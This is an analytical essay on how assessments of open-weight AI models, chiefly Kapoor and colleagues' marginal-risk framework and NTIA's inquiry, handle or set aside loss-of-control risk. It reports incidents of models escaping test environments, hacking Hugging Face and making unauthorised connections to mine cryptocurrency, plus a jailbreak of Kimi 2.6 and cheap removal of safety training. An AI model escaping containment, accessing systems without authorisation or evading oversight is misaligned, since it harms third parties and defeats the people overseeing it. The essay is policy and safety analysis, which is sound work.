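# How misuse-centered assessments of open-weight AI models handle autonomous AI risk

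## Open weights, misuse and loss of control

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People have long disagreed about whether developers should release their most capable models in this form, and much of the debate concerns what malicious people could do with them. Far less space goes to the danger that an AI system might act against or outside human intentions, whether or not anyone meant harm. The two best-known assessments of 2024 both call this danger speculative in a note. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. The other assessment is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency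 of the US Commerce Department. An endnote to its glossary refers to the "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems will evade human control.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also deliberately leave loss of control out of the risks they identify in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

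### What a developer hands over

A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. A developer that publishes the weights has in effect published the model, even if it withholds the training data and code, as most do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because outsiders can repurpose such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

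Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine or on rented servers, so hospitals and banks can use it without sending their data to the developer. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect abuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. People do this to add a language or a specialty, and also to remove the safety training, which costs little. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which surveys results on removing safety training, reports that one group of researchers undid that of the largest Llama 2 chat model for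 under $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. The survey also includes researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, though a developer can shut down such a service.

Many downloaders don't have to do even this much work, because someone has already done it for them. Modifying a model so that it stops refusing requests is known as "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, brings up more than 8,000 models. That count doesn't measure how many people run them or for what purpose. Anyone can also pass a model on, modified or not. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing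 protocol that no single party controls.

All this costs the developer three powers that the owner of a closed model keeps:

- Monitoring. A closed developer can watch for suspicious use and ban the account. An open-weight developer by default sees nothing, although Kapoor and colleagues note that companies which host models commercially know what they are running and could help.
- Patching. A closed developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. A corrected open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.
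- Withdrawal. A developer can take the files off its own site, but not off other people's disks. License terms can forbid a use, and are hard to enforce against someone who ignores them.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, and most of the worry about open weights, of whatever kind, stems from the fact that the release can't be undone.

### Misuse and autonomous AI risk

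Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to plan a biological attack or run a phishing campaign. The usual defenses target that person. The model refuses the request, or the developer closes the account. Autonomous AI risk is the risk of harm from misaligned or uncontrolled AI action rather than from a user's intent.

Misalignment, autonomy and loss of control are also distinct. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out long, open-ended tasks without human direction. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers often treat misalignment and loss of control as the same thing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes this, arguing that people can lose control in many other ways. A misaligned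 system might also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A highly autonomous system may still do exactly what its owner wants.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Taken literally, this would mean that the developer of an open-weight model loses control of every copy on the day of release, even if no AI misbehaves. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fits open-weight models better because it requires that AI systems come to operate outside *anyone's* control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A person who runs a downloaded copy can normally still switch it off, so whether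 control is lost depends on whether that person remains able and willing to do so.

That definition also sets a high bar. The same work, published in February 2026, judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level that would enable loss of control in this sense. The incidents below are smaller failures, though some observers call one of them a loss of control.

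### Three routes to loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions that must all hold for an AI system to escape human control. The system must be capable of undermining that control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and someone must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do damage. One company has a large say in all three when a model is closed, but the developer of an open-weight model supplies most of the capability, while the propensity and the opportunity to do damage may come from people the developer has never heard of. This gives at least three routes to loss of control.

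Training itself can produce a misaligned model, because developers reward what they can measure and the model may learn something slightly different from what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This kind of error is harmless in a game but could do damage in a system with an internet connection. According to the AFP story in Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found in March 2026 that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorization and then tried to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative.

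A flaw of this sort exists before the weights are published, but publication multiplies the copies that have it, and nobody can force a fix on those copies. However, outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a closed one, so they might find the flaw sooner. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that nobody can answer by looking at misuse.

A careless operator can cause the same outcome without ill intent, by removing safeguards or giving an agent wider permissions than its task needs. The operator may not even know that a model's safety training has weakened, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it, and Özcan and colleagues report that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

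In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been testing how well two of its closed models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack requests for the test. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company*, nobody had instructed them to do this. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, but that the immediate consequences were limited.

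"Careless" is perhaps a harsh word for OpenAI here. Testers have to lower a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defended the practice to AFP. The failure was in the containment. It is also unclear whether the operator alone was at fault. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organization Palisade Research, told AFP that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out. If he is right, the case also belongs under misalignment, as one would expect if escape requires both propensity and opportunity.

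The case does help with a point that is easy to get wrong about removing safeguards. A model that refuses nothing is, on the face of it, more obedient than before, and obedience is not misalignment. But a refusal also restrains what an agent does halfway through a task, when no human has asked for the particular step. Take the refusals away and an agent that hits on a break-in as a useful means to its assigned end has one less thing in its path. Anyone with an open-weight model and some spare hardware can set up those conditions without an isolated test environment. (Openness also helped clean up. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial closed models refused to handle the hacking material, and its staff turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own servers.)

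Finally, a person might set an agent loose on purpose, perhaps out of malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions people who think less human control over AI would be good, and people who grow attached to an AI system and want to free it from its restrictions.

A week-long test by Mindgard, an AI security company, gives a partial idea of how this might go. Its researchers interfered with the standing instructions that govern the answers of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, until it responded as though it were in a safe testing area. They then told it to think up uses for its new freedom, and it offered plans for weapons and an assassination. Later it wrote the instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions than it had. CBS News reports that Mindgard's founder was struck less by the jailbreak (the trick that gets a model past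 its safeguards) than by how the model went on producing material without further prompting.

Mindgard's jailbreak is weak evidence that an agent could escape control. The reported output was only text, no system left anyone's control, and Mindgard sells protection against such attacks. One of its researchers suggested that a jailbroken agent could in theory spawn a swarm of others, but Mindgard did not demonstrate this. The jailbreak also relied on instructions, a method that people use on closed models too. Open weights matter here because Moonshot would have no way of knowing if someone used the method outside a test.

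Someone who deliberately sets a downloaded AI agent loose is misusing a model in the ordinary sense, and the result could be a system that nobody controls, including the person who released it. Deliberate release can therefore involve both misuse and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios partly by whether someone designed or instructed the system to undermine control, and adds that researchers have so far paid most attention to unintentional cases. Research on the misuse of open weights, meanwhile, has mostly dealt with weapons, hacking, fraud and abusive imagery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses open weights as a misuse problem and puts loss of control under a separate heading, where the stated concern is developers who automate their own oversight. Both bodies of research can thus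 overlook the person who deliberately releases an agent, though an assessor who studies only misuse still has a reason to consider that person.

### Marginal risk and the two questions

Both 2024 assessments judge open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by closed models, existing technology or previously released models. The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on what the assessor uses as the baseline for comparison.

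Kapoor and colleagues found the research at the time too weak to characterize the marginal risk of open models across several kinds of misuse. NTIA found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. Neither conclusion is based on a detailed analysis of an AI system acting on its own.

The first question is what people who assess open-weight models have said about autonomy, and whether they analyzed it, mentioned it or set it aside. The second is whether their choice of scope changed their conclusions, in particular by tilting them toward openness. A gap in coverage does not show that it did. Loss of control might be just as likely with closed models, as the OpenAI case could suggest. If so, leaving it out of a marginal-risk analysis would have changed the analysis very little.

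## 2023 to early 2024: loss of control enters the US policy question

Loss of control was part of US policy on open-weight models before the two 2024 assessments were written. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that listed it among the dangers of the models NTIA then had to report on. A policy paper had described it in nearly the same wording in July 2023.

### Two papers from 2023

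*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for governments to regulate "frontier" models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could severely endanger public safety. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper covered accidents as well as misuse. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personally tailored disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

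In a note on control evasion, they admit that nobody knows whether AI systems will develop both the ability and the tendency to deceive their users. But they think it rash to dismiss the possibility, and they cite researchers who argue that current training methods might produce deception by default.

The subject gets a modest amount of space after that. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to test a model's controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends, separately from its dangerous capabilities. The tests they suggest range from how often a model makes things up to whether it can deceive its evaluators about its capabilities. They also want researchers to look inside models for the causes of behavior. For example, a model may be able to manipulate people if it internally represents what a user believes and this affects what it tells that user is true.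 They expect controllability tests to be harder to design than tests for dangerous capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues' concerns about open weights are nearly all about misuse. Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars and running one costs far less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it, and publishing the weights gives them access. The paper calls open release potentially "an important public good" but suggests holding back dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe. It also says developers should be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice, which they can't do once they have published the weights. Of the paper's reasons for caution, only this one applies equally to a model that misbehaves by itself.

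The same July 2023 paper contains an early version of the marginal-risk test. It proposes that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. Its example is a weapon whose instructions are already easy to find. The paper does not treat this test as a reason to drop control evasion from the list.

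*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) directly addresses whether to release such models openly. Three people worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. The paper describes "self-proliferation", in which a model evades monitoring, acquires money and computing power without its user's or developer's consent, or copies its own weights out of the developer's control. It calls these abilities "more speculative" than the other dangers but says they could pose extreme risks, especially if people build the models into critical infrastructure.

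The paper discusses self-proliferation in two sentences and mentions it briefly in a later list of flaws. It devotes about four pages to malicious use, covering influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, hacking and weapons, and how cheaply people could do these things with a downloaded model.

The list of flaws comes from a short section on what happens to a model's faults after release. Its reasoning also fits self-proliferation rather well, though Seger and colleagues do not pursue this. Other developers fine-tune a released model, connect it to other software, or use it in ways that nobody assessed. The section's examples include AutoGPT, an open-source program that keeps prompting a model so it can work toward a larger goal by itself. Testing only the bare model before release does not cover that combination. AutoGPT ran on OpenAI's closed models, so none of this requires open weights,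 but the developer of a closed model can at least watch what people do with it. People may also refuse a safety patch because it often removes abilities they want.

Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first, but they don't claim that any model of 2023 had reached that point. Their list of what might make a model too risky includes help with weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation, but no longer includes self-proliferation. They say outside testers should look for power-seeking behavior, but their specific advice for release decisions is to ask how people could alter the model to misuse it.

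The paper says very little about autonomous AI risk but still argues against releasing some models, which weakens the suspicion that a focus on misuse favors openness. Both defenders of open weights and people who wanted to restrict release called autonomous AI risk speculative.

Seger and colleagues also weigh the claim that open weights help safety researchers, which bears on misalignment at least as much as on misuse. Alignment research typically requires fine-tuning, and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) requires nearly full access. But in 2023 they thought opening the most capable models would not yet help interpretability much, because its methods did not work on models that large and outside researchers sometimes lacked the computers to run them. Seger and colleagues preferred to give selected researchers special access.

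### The executive order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model". (The order is no longer in force. Another order rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) The term covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It also covers models that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

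- making it much easier for non-experts to create, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

This control-evasion clause resembles the phrase in Anderljung and colleagues too closely for coincidence. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training as a possible threshold for regulation, and the order uses the same figure as its interim threshold for reporting duties. The order's list omits disinformation, which Anderljung and colleagues include in theirs. This does not prove that the drafters worked from the paper, since both documents could have drawn on an earlier one.

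The new wording is more ambiguous than the old. In Anderljung and colleagues' version, the model does the evading. A model that "permits" evasion could instead be a tool that a person uses to hide something from the authorities. The sentence after the examples somewhat encourages this reading, because it says that a model still meets the definition if it has safeguards to stop *users* from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. Such safeguards are irrelevant when a model acts without a user's prompting. Most readers will still take the clause to be about AI systems, because "human control" would be an odd name for what a criminal is trying to escape.

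In its annotated copy of the order, the think tank CNAS (2023) calls all three examples potential national security risks. One annotator, Paul Scharre, explains that the definition covers models with safeguards because safety training is so easy to undo.

The order's reporting rules were plainer about autonomy. Companies developing such models had to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a system's flaws, to the government. Until official guidance on those tests existed, companies had to include any results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", along with results on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The order was less specific about the government's own testing for self-replication. It gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of where new evaluation guidance should concentrate, and told the Department of Energy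 to build tools for assessing nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats.

Section 4.6 of the order covers open weights. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and then send the president a report on the "potential benefits, risks, and implications" of making the weights of dual-use foundation models widely available, with policy recommendations. This wording does not limit the report to misuse, and the order's definition of dual-use foundation models, which applied to the report, includes the control-evasion clause.

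NTIA had the authority to examine autonomous AI risk in depth, and a strong hint that the president's office thought the subject relevant, but the general terms of the mandate did not require NTIA to do so. The three dangers in the definition are only examples, and a model could meet the definition by being good at weapons design alone. NTIA also had to report on "risks" in general, which meant choosing which ones to treat at length.

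### What NTIA asked the public

NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, in the Federal Register on February 26, 2024, and accepted comments until March 27. None of its nine numbered questions, most of which have several parts, mentions autonomy, deception or AI systems that escape control.

The control-evasion clause does not appear in NTIA's request. NTIA gives the definition of a dual-use foundation model twice, and both times stops just before the three examples. It doesn't seem to have singled out this clause, because the weapons and cyber examples are also missing and NTIA states that it is using the order's terms as the order defines them. But elsewhere in the introduction NTIA does discuss misuse, including malicious actors, fake intimate images and mass disinformation. The closest the introduction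 comes to mentioning an AI system acting on its own is "failures of effective oversight", which NTIA lists as one of three possible causes of harm, alongside misuse and a lack of accountability. That phrase could just as well refer to regulators failing to oversee companies.

Question 1 is about definitions, mainly of "open" and "widely available." NTIA also asks how long open models take to match closed ones. That lag matters as much for autonomous AI risk as for misuse, because it determines how much warning people get from watching closed models first.

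Most of the material on risk comes under question 2, where NTIA asks how the risks of published weights compare with those of unpublished ones. Part (a) asks what the risks are, so a respondent could have discussed misaligned models there. NTIA then asks about equity and privacy, and in part (d) about new ways in which "state or non-state actors" could use the weights to create or worsen security risks. Here NTIA most clearly presupposes a human wrongdoer. It also asks for the most detail in this part, including how those risks compare with the risks from closed models and from other kinds of software and information. After a part on differences between jurisdictions, NTIA asks which of the risks raised so far are the most severe and the most likely, so loss of control could be ranked only if the respondent had already raised it.

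In one part of Question 3, which concerns benefits, NTIA asks how published weights could make AI safer and more trustworthy and help the public prepare for AI risks. This part does not mention alignment, but a researcher who studies deception in open-weight models could have answered it at length. In this request, misalignment therefore fits more naturally among the benefits of openness, as something outsiders can study, than among the risks.

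In question 4, NTIA asks whether publishing other components alongside the weights would make a difference, which has no particular bearing on autonomy. Question 5, on safety and technical matters, is more relevant. NTIA asks which evaluations can help determine the risks of releasing a model, and a test for self-replication would be one. It asks about safeguards in similarly open terms. One part uses the phrase "regain control", but this means control over weights that have already spread, not over a system's behavior. NTIA also asks how to store weights so that nobody distributes them by accident. That question would cover the self-copying model that Seger and colleagues imagined, although nothing in the wording suggests that NTIA was thinking of one.

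Question 6 covers law and business, such as licenses and competition. In question 7, on governance, NTIA asks, among other things, whether particular people or organizations should have access to open-weight models. This again treats whoever holds the weights as the source of danger. Just before that, though, NTIA mentions "responsible capability scaling policies" as a possible way to decide how available to make a model. At least one such policy, Anthropic's, already covered autonomy. Seger and colleagues quote it as saying that "low level autonomous capabilities" are enough to move a model into a higher safety category, even if the model gives no extra help to a malicious user.

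NTIA ends with two broad questions. In question 8 it asks how anyone can plan for unforeseen risks, whether computing power is a useful threshold in the long term, and whether there are better measures of risk. In question 9 it asks what else it should consider. It also says in the request's instructions that the questions are not exhaustive and that people may raise relevant ones of their own.

Commenters could submit evidence on loss of control, but they had to raise the subject themselves, whereas NTIA had asked about malicious use. NTIA planned to draw on the replies for its report to the president, so how well that record covered loss of control depended a good deal on who chose to respond.

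## February 2024: the marginal-risk framework and what it leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues released *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* on February 27, 2024, the day after NTIA's questions appeared in the Federal Register. The paper has 25 authors from 16 organizations. More than half were academics, and some of the others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open-weight models. The authors note that their views are not necessarily those of their employers.

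Kapoor and colleagues complained that people made claims about the dangers of open models without saying what they were comparing those models with. The post announcing their paper gives an example. In October 2023, MIT researchers studied what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight language model about making a pandemic pathogen, and concluded that avoiding the spread of model weights appeared to be necessary. They did not check how much of the same information was already on the internet, although their recommendation depended on that comparison. RAND and OpenAI later made the comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet. These results don't show that there is no difference, and they apply only to the models of the time.

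### Marginal risk as intentional misuse

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they "increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. One could make the same comparison for any danger, but this definition covers only intentional misuse. It excludes an AI system that escapes control, as well as ordinary accidents, such as a badly fine-tuned medical model that gives dangerous advice.

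The paper later asks more broadly what additional risk society faces because of open models, without mentioning anyone's intent. But it applies this question only to "misuse vectors", meaning particular ways to do harm on purpose, such as phishing. The abstract says the framework is for understanding "risks of misuse", so the paper does not claim to cover every danger.

The paper limits its marginal-risk framework to misuse, but nothing in its account of how open models differ from closed ones requires that limit. The differences it lists, such as freer modification and the developer's inability to monitor use or recall copies, matter whether the harm starts with a user or with the model.

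The paper comes closest to addressing autonomous risk when it discusses modification. Kapoor and colleagues mention that users can remove a model's safety training, or "alignment", and cite an earlier post by three of them titled "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones". If that title is right, removing alignment mainly removes protection against accidents, which the definition of marginal risk omits. The paper does not discuss this implication.

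### The six steps

The framework is a list of six things that a complete analysis of any one misuse vector should contain:

1. *Threat identification.* The analyst names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government would go about it differently.
2. *Existing risk.* The analyst works out how much of this harm occurs without open models. Criminals sent scam emails long before they had language models to write them.
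3. *Existing defenses.* These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst shows what open models add to the existing risk, given those defenses. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing. An AI-written scam email adds little if filters catch it as reliably as one that a person wrote.
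5. *Ease of defense.* Defenders will react, so the analyst should consider how they could adapt and whether open models might help them, for instance by detecting disinformation.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of how capable models will become or how cheap they will be to run.

In the fourth step, an analyst can compare open release with the world as it is, or with a hypothetical case in which the developer offers the same model only through its own service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed alternative is safe. Users get around the safeguards on closed models too, so the analyst has to examine how well those safeguards work.

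Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework from threat modeling in computer security, where analysts start with an attacker and ask what the attacker could do. This is why the first step is to identify "the potential malicious actors and their resources". An AI system acting on its own has no such actor behind it, though the later steps rely less on one. The paper does not discuss how the steps might apply to such a system.

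### Six incomplete analyses out of seven

Kapoor and colleagues then scored earlier research against the six steps. They identified seven misuse vectors in the literature, chose one study for each, and marked whether it addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. The fourth step matters most because it covers the marginal risk itself. The table shows how they scored each study on that step and some of what they found missing.

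| Misuse vector | Evidence of marginal risk | Some of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim) | Absent | How well protections in email services and operating systems work |
| Cybersecurity | Absent | Any comparison with closed models or with information online |
| Disinformation | Absent | Whether cheaper content changes minds, and what it costs to distribute |
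| Biosecurity | Absent | A comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | A direct comparison with closed models |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Partial | A comparison with closed models and older tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Nothing |

Only the study of child sexual abuse material met all six requirements. It found that less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and users had disabled its watermarks. The study also explained how a surge of computer-generated material would burden the police and the moderators who look for real victims. Although the existing problem was small, the study made a convincing case that open models would make it worse.

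Kapoor and colleagues drew on two 2023 papers that discuss AI systems evading human control, but took up the parts about misuse. The cybersecurity entry is the paper by Seger and colleagues, which also discusses models that copy themselves or acquire money without permission. Kapoor and colleagues scored only its treatment of cyberattacks. They cite the other paper, by Anderljung and colleagues, for the point that more capable models can do more harm when people misuse them.

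The six-out-of-seven count is based on one study per misuse vector, so it doesn't represent the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues considered a study eligible if it analyzed the misuse and discussed openness in some way, even if it didn't compare open models with anything. Several of the low scores therefore went to studies that weren't designed to measure marginal risk. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, well before most of the models at issue. A different choice of studies might have changed the count, though I doubt it would have made much difference in biosecurity, where the missing comparison was a real gap.

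Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily a flawed one. A study can be right about everything it measures and still not show whether open release increases risk. A missing analysis is also not evidence that the marginal risk is low. In the announcement, Kapoor and colleagues add that even good evidence of minimal risk today is not "absolute evidence" about the future, because the assumptions behind it may change.

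### Low risk in one case, considerable risk in another

To show how a full analysis might look, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves, and called the results preliminary.

One risk the authors assessed was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws. Attackers have long had tools for this, and defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the task with open models. Closed models offered attackers much the same help. When the authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both models' answers noted that the code might write more data into memory than the space could hold. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to block such requests, because security engineers and criminals ask the same question. The authors concluded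 that the marginal risk was low.

Kapoor and colleagues say that conclusion assumes defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense won't shift dramatically as models improve. The conclusion also covers only the search for flaws. They say that writing malware needs a separate analysis, and complain that researchers often lump the two together.

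The paper's other case was digitally altered intimate imagery made without the consent of the people shown. This too predates open models. People had used Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot running on cruder technology had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women. But users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed models can enforce restrictions that users of open models can easily remove. The paper found considerable marginal risk, with real victims already, and no easy defense.

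So the paper does find that open models can cause harm, but it does not recommend withholding the weights in this case. Many of these image models run on a laptop or a phone, so the authors think stopping their spread is generally infeasible. They favor action against the distribution of models tailored for this purpose and of the images themselves.

### The takeover footnote

The only mention of AI systems that seize control is in footnote 3, attached to the sentence that lists the seven misuse vectors. According to the footnote, some people think foundation models might contribute to existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) through "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here". The footnote gives no argument for excluding these scenarios beyond the word "speculative". Two of the authors later set out their broader outlook on AI at length.

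The footnote puts "open" in parentheses before "foundation models", perhaps because the authors thought that takeover, if it could happen at all, could happen with any foundation model and so had little to do with openness. That would have been a decent marginal-risk argument, but they don't make it, and it would need evidence like any other.

The footnote also addresses only takeover, the extreme case of autonomous AI risk. An agent could deceive its operator, copy itself to another server or break into a company's network to finish a task without taking over anything. The paper doesn't explicitly exclude these smaller failures or call them speculative. Its definition of marginal risk leaves them out because it requires intent, and nobody intended them.

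In their recommendations, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers for realistic threat models "or arguments for why speculative threat models yield generalizable evidence", which leaves room for research on risks considered speculative. A researcher studying autonomous AI risk could offer such an argument, for example that a laboratory test of self-copying shows something about what a model would do outside the laboratory.

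### The limits the authors admit

Kapoor and colleagues name three limits to the framework. First, it cannot fully guide release decisions because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it does not count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Second, it covers only known risks, not "unknown unknowns", which they describe as risks that nobody has any prior understanding of. Third, it can be used to identify where developers and other companies need to coordinate, for instance to keep abusive images off social media, but it cannot make them coordinate.

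Loss of control was already a known risk when the paper was published, so it does not belong under unknown unknowns. Biden's executive order had mentioned the evasion of human control four months earlier, and the paper deliberately excluded takeover scenarios. More importantly, this omission limits the framework's use in release decisions. A developer who completed all six steps for all seven misuse vectors, and found little marginal risk in any of them, would still not have assessed the risk of the model acting autonomously.

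### The conference version and the companion publications

In July 2024 the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position* (2024), short for its expanded title. The abstract hardly changed. Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 as an example, and the abstract now says that the properties of open models "mediate" their benefits and risks, rather than lead to them. It still refers to "risks of misuse". Kapoor and colleagues' project page, which lists the paper as an ICML oral presentation, also keeps the definition with "intentional misuse". The page has no equivalent of the takeover footnote, so someone who reads only that page won't learn that the framework deliberately excludes anything.

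Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) also limit their earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, to misuse. They ask how far open models increase risk compared with closed models or existing technology, and later narrow the question to misuse, explaining that policy attention to the risks of open models is "largely motivated by their potential for malicious use". They do not discuss autonomy or loss of control. When they mention developers giving up control, they mean control over what users do.

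This is at least a reason for the scope, and the February paper gives none. It describes the debate fairly, since even the researchers who wanted to restrict open release in 2023 wrote mostly about misuse. But it is a reason to discuss misuse first, and has no bearing on whether autonomous AI risk is real or whether open release would increase it. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the executive order several times without mentioning its control-evasion clause.

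The brief is blunter about the evidence for misuse than the paper that followed. Bommasani and colleagues call the weakness of that evidence "striking" and argue that for several dangers the best place to intervene is "downstream", after someone has used the model. A person who learns about a pathogen still needs a laboratory, and sellers of DNA can screen their customers. Most propagandists can produce plenty of text but have more trouble getting anyone to see it. The researchers also object that licensing models by the computing power used to train them would miss the best-documented harms, because the image models behind those harms take far less computing power to train.

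*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an AI as Normal Technology post on the brief, goes further than the brief and calls the evidence on biological and cyber risks "overstated". It also supports investment in early warning signs of future risks from foundation models, including open ones. That recommendation is not limited to misuse, and a test for self-replication would be an obvious candidate, but the post does not suggest one.

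*Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a three-page article published in *Science* in October 2024, has the same title and the same ten authors as the brief. Its abstract repeats the brief's wording in describing the possibility that open models pose "distinct risks to society" as an emerging concern, then turns to the burdens that proposed rules could place on open developers. By then, the main subject had shifted from the framework for measuring risk to the side effects of regulation.

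### How the findings traveled

Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) presents the findings to NTIA in a comment dated March 27, the submission deadline. Twenty-one people signed it in a personal capacity, 16 of whom co-wrote the February paper. It recommends that NTIA make marginal risk central to its report, and defines the term as the extent to which open models "increase risk" relative to closed models or existing technologies, with no reference to intent. It then reviews the same seven misuse vectors as the February paper, but has no footnote on takeover.

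An official who read only the comment could easily have taken the seven vectors for the full list of dangers. The comment's conclusions are also a little firmer than the paper's. The paper called six analyses "incomplete", but the comment says the studies in those six areas "do not provide persuasive evidence" and omits the caveat that incomplete does not mean flawed. The comment puts the burden of proof on those who claim that open models pose unique risks, and says that substantial requirements for developers need substantial empirical evidence. It does acknowledge considerable harm from intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

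Stefano Maffulli, a co-author from the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, introduced the paper to that organization's readers in *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*. He reports that there is insufficient evidence to characterize the marginal risk of open models. That sentence omits the word "misuse", which appears later in the article. He also hopes for a debate grounded in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". That emphasis is his own, since the framework's sixth step asks analysts to state their forecasts and the caution in the paper's announcement was about the future.

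Other accounts of the paper varied in how much of its scope they kept. AIPGWG (2024), an AI policy working group that also sent recommendations to NTIA, quoted the definition in a footnote with "intentional misuse" intact. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting at Columbia University, lists all six steps accurately. But its summary says the paper reviews work on "the risks of open foundation models" in general and often finds the evidence lacking. Someone who knew the paper only from that summary would reasonably think it had examined loss of control and found little evidence for it.

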